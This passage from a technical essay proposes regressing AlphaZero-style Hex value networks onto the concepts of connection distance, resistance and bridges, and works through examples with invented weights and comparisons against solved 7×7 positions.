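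Gao, Hayward and Müller, in *Move Prediction using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in Hex*, trained a network to predict the moves of the program MoHex 2.0. Without search, the network played about as well as the resistance evaluation of Wolve, another strong program. This doesn't show that the network computes resistance, because two equally strong evaluations can still disagree about many positions.

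*Neurohex* (2016) first trained a network to reproduce move values based on resistance, then improved it through reinforcement learning. The final network was much stronger than the resistance heuristic. A regression on its early checkpoints would probably give resistance a large weight, but only because the network had been trained on that measure. An AlphaZero network that starts from random weights is better for studying which concepts emerge on their own.

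### A proposed value regression for Hex

The following design is a proposal. It adapts the chess regression to three concepts, each measured from the point of view of the player to move:

| Concept | Definition |
|---|---|
| Distance, d | Opponent's connection distance minus the player's own |
| Resistance, r | log(opponent's resistance / the player's own) |
| Bridges, g | The player's non-overlapping bridges minus the opponent's |

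The model is

v̂ = tanh(w₁d + w₂r + w₃g + b)

Suppose, with invented weights, that w₁ = 0.30, w₂ = 0.80, w₃ = 0.05 and b = 0.25. The player to move needs three more stones and the opponent needs four, so d = 1. Their resistances are 2 and 3, so r = log(3/2) = 0.405. The player also has one more bridge. Then

v̂ = tanh(0.30 + 0.324 + 0.05 + 0.25) = tanh(0.924) ≈ 0.73

The constant b measures the advantage of having the move when the players are otherwise level. This advantage was almost zero in the regression on Fairy-Stockfish's chess games, but it should matter far more in Hex, because when both players need the same number of stones to win, the one who moves next is ahead. The advantage may also change as the board fills, so the analyst could add a term for the share of occupied cells.

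In a report on a 2003 tournament, the International Computer Games Association (ICGA, 2003) notes that evaluations are usually more optimistic just after a player's own move, which probably explained some weak early play by the Hex program Mongoose. If an analyst scores every position from Black's point of view instead of that of the player to move, the model needs a separate term for whose turn it is.

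Before computing the concepts, the analyst should fill in dead and captured cells. The network should still receive the original board, because the aim is to explain its evaluation of that position. Sometimes the fill completes a winning chain, which makes one player's resistance zero and the logarithm infinite. The simplest solution is to exclude these positions and report how many there were.

Distance and resistance will probably be highly correlated, since a short path lowers both. The analyst should therefore fit them separately and together, and compare the predictions on held-out games. If adding resistance hardly improves the fit, its separate weight means little. Bridges also overlap with resistance if the circuit contains links for virtual connections. One version of the model could leave out these links and count bridges separately, and another could include the links and leave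 out the bridge count.

As in the chess study, every checkpoint should evaluate the same positions, with a separate fit for each checkpoint. Jones's 21 checkpoints would allow a direct comparison with the probes. The analyst could also fit the concepts to the search value q at each checkpoint. If the search accounts for bridges before the network does, the bridge weight should rise earlier in the fits to q than in the fits to v.

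Hex also permits a cleaner test of whether the network uses a concept than chess, where almost any edit to a position changes several things that matter. An analyst can find a Hex position with two dead cells and place a black stone in one and a white stone in the other. The true result, the player to move and the difference in stones all stay the same. If v changes, the network is responding to something irrelevant to the result. The analyst could then measure how much of the regression's residual comes from such mistakes.

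### Comparison with the true values

On small boards, an analyst can also compare the network with perfect play. *Solving 7x7 Hex* (Hayward, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004) presents an algorithm that determines the winner of any position on that board by finding a winning virtual connection. The true value of a position is either 1 or −1 for the player to move.

In *Experiments with Hex in OpenSpiel and AlphaZero*, Daliri (2022) trained agents for 6×6 and 8×8 boards and checked their moves in positions that MoHex had solved. Starting each training game with one or more forced moves helped the agents learn faster. Daliri had argued that self-play rarely explores bad moves, so an agent may not know how to respond to them. A regression sample should therefore include both ordinary positions from the agent's games and positions from more varied openings, with a separate fit for each.

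Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained AlphaZero networks for 7×7 Hex and compared their value estimates with MoHex's exact results in 445 positions from random play. More simulations per move during training made the estimates more accurate. The paper doesn't regress these estimates onto human concepts, but its method supplies the targets that such a regression would need.

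A regression would need more positions, however. With 445 positions, half of them wins, and uncorrelated concepts, the standard error of a standardised weight in a linear fit could be as high as 1/√445 ≈ 0.05. A correlation of 0.95 between distance and resistance could raise it to about 0.15 for those two weights. With 10,000 positions, these standard errors would be about 0.01 and 0.03. MoHex solves most 7×7 positions in less than a minute on average, so solving 10,000 at one minute each would take about a week on one machine.

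The 9×9 board that Lovering and colleagues used is harder. According to a University of Alberta course page, Jing Yang found a winning strategy for the first player in 2003, but it covers only the positions that can arise when the first player follows it. For arbitrary 9×9 positions, an analyst would need a solver and might have to choose boards with many stones, which would leave out the opening.

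The same concepts can then predict three targets over the same positions: the network's output v, the average result when the network's agent plays the position against itself many times, and the true value. All three fits should use squared error, because absolute error doesn't suit targets that are always 1 or −1. Suppose that the fits give these invented weights:

| Target | Distance | Resistance | Resistance ÷ distance |
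|---|---|---|---|
| Network output | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Average self-play result | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| True value | 0.60 | 1.20 | 2.0 |

Mistakes in self-play make results less predictable, which pulls v towards zero and shrinks its weights, so the larger weights for the true value don't mean that the network undervalues both concepts. The ratios in the table are more informative. The network relies more on resistance, relative to distance, than the true values justify, but it matches the results of its own games, so the mismatch comes from how its agent plays. If the self-play results had given a ratio of 2.0, the error would have been in the network's value.

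Fits to the true value can also fail if the model includes a concept for having a winning virtual connection. Every position with that concept is a win, so a larger weight always improves the fit slightly, and the weight has no finite best value. The analyst can avoid this by leaving the concept out or adding a small ridge penalty to all three fits.

Boige and colleagues also trained networks with approximate value iteration, which learns from the values one move ahead instead of from the results of finished games. In Hex, these networks estimated the true values more accurately than AlphaZero did at any search budget tested, up to 512 simulations per move. Fitting the same concepts to both kinds of network could help explain the difference. If the concepts' weights had similar ratios in both fits but the more accurate network had smaller residuals against the true values, its advantage would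 probably come from something outside the three concepts, such as ladders.

The link function needs checking in these networks because their value heads have no final tanh and can output numbers above 1 or below −1, which a tanh model can't reproduce. The analyst could also fit a plain weighted sum, or limit the outputs to between −1 and 1 before fitting, and see whether the ratios between the weights change.
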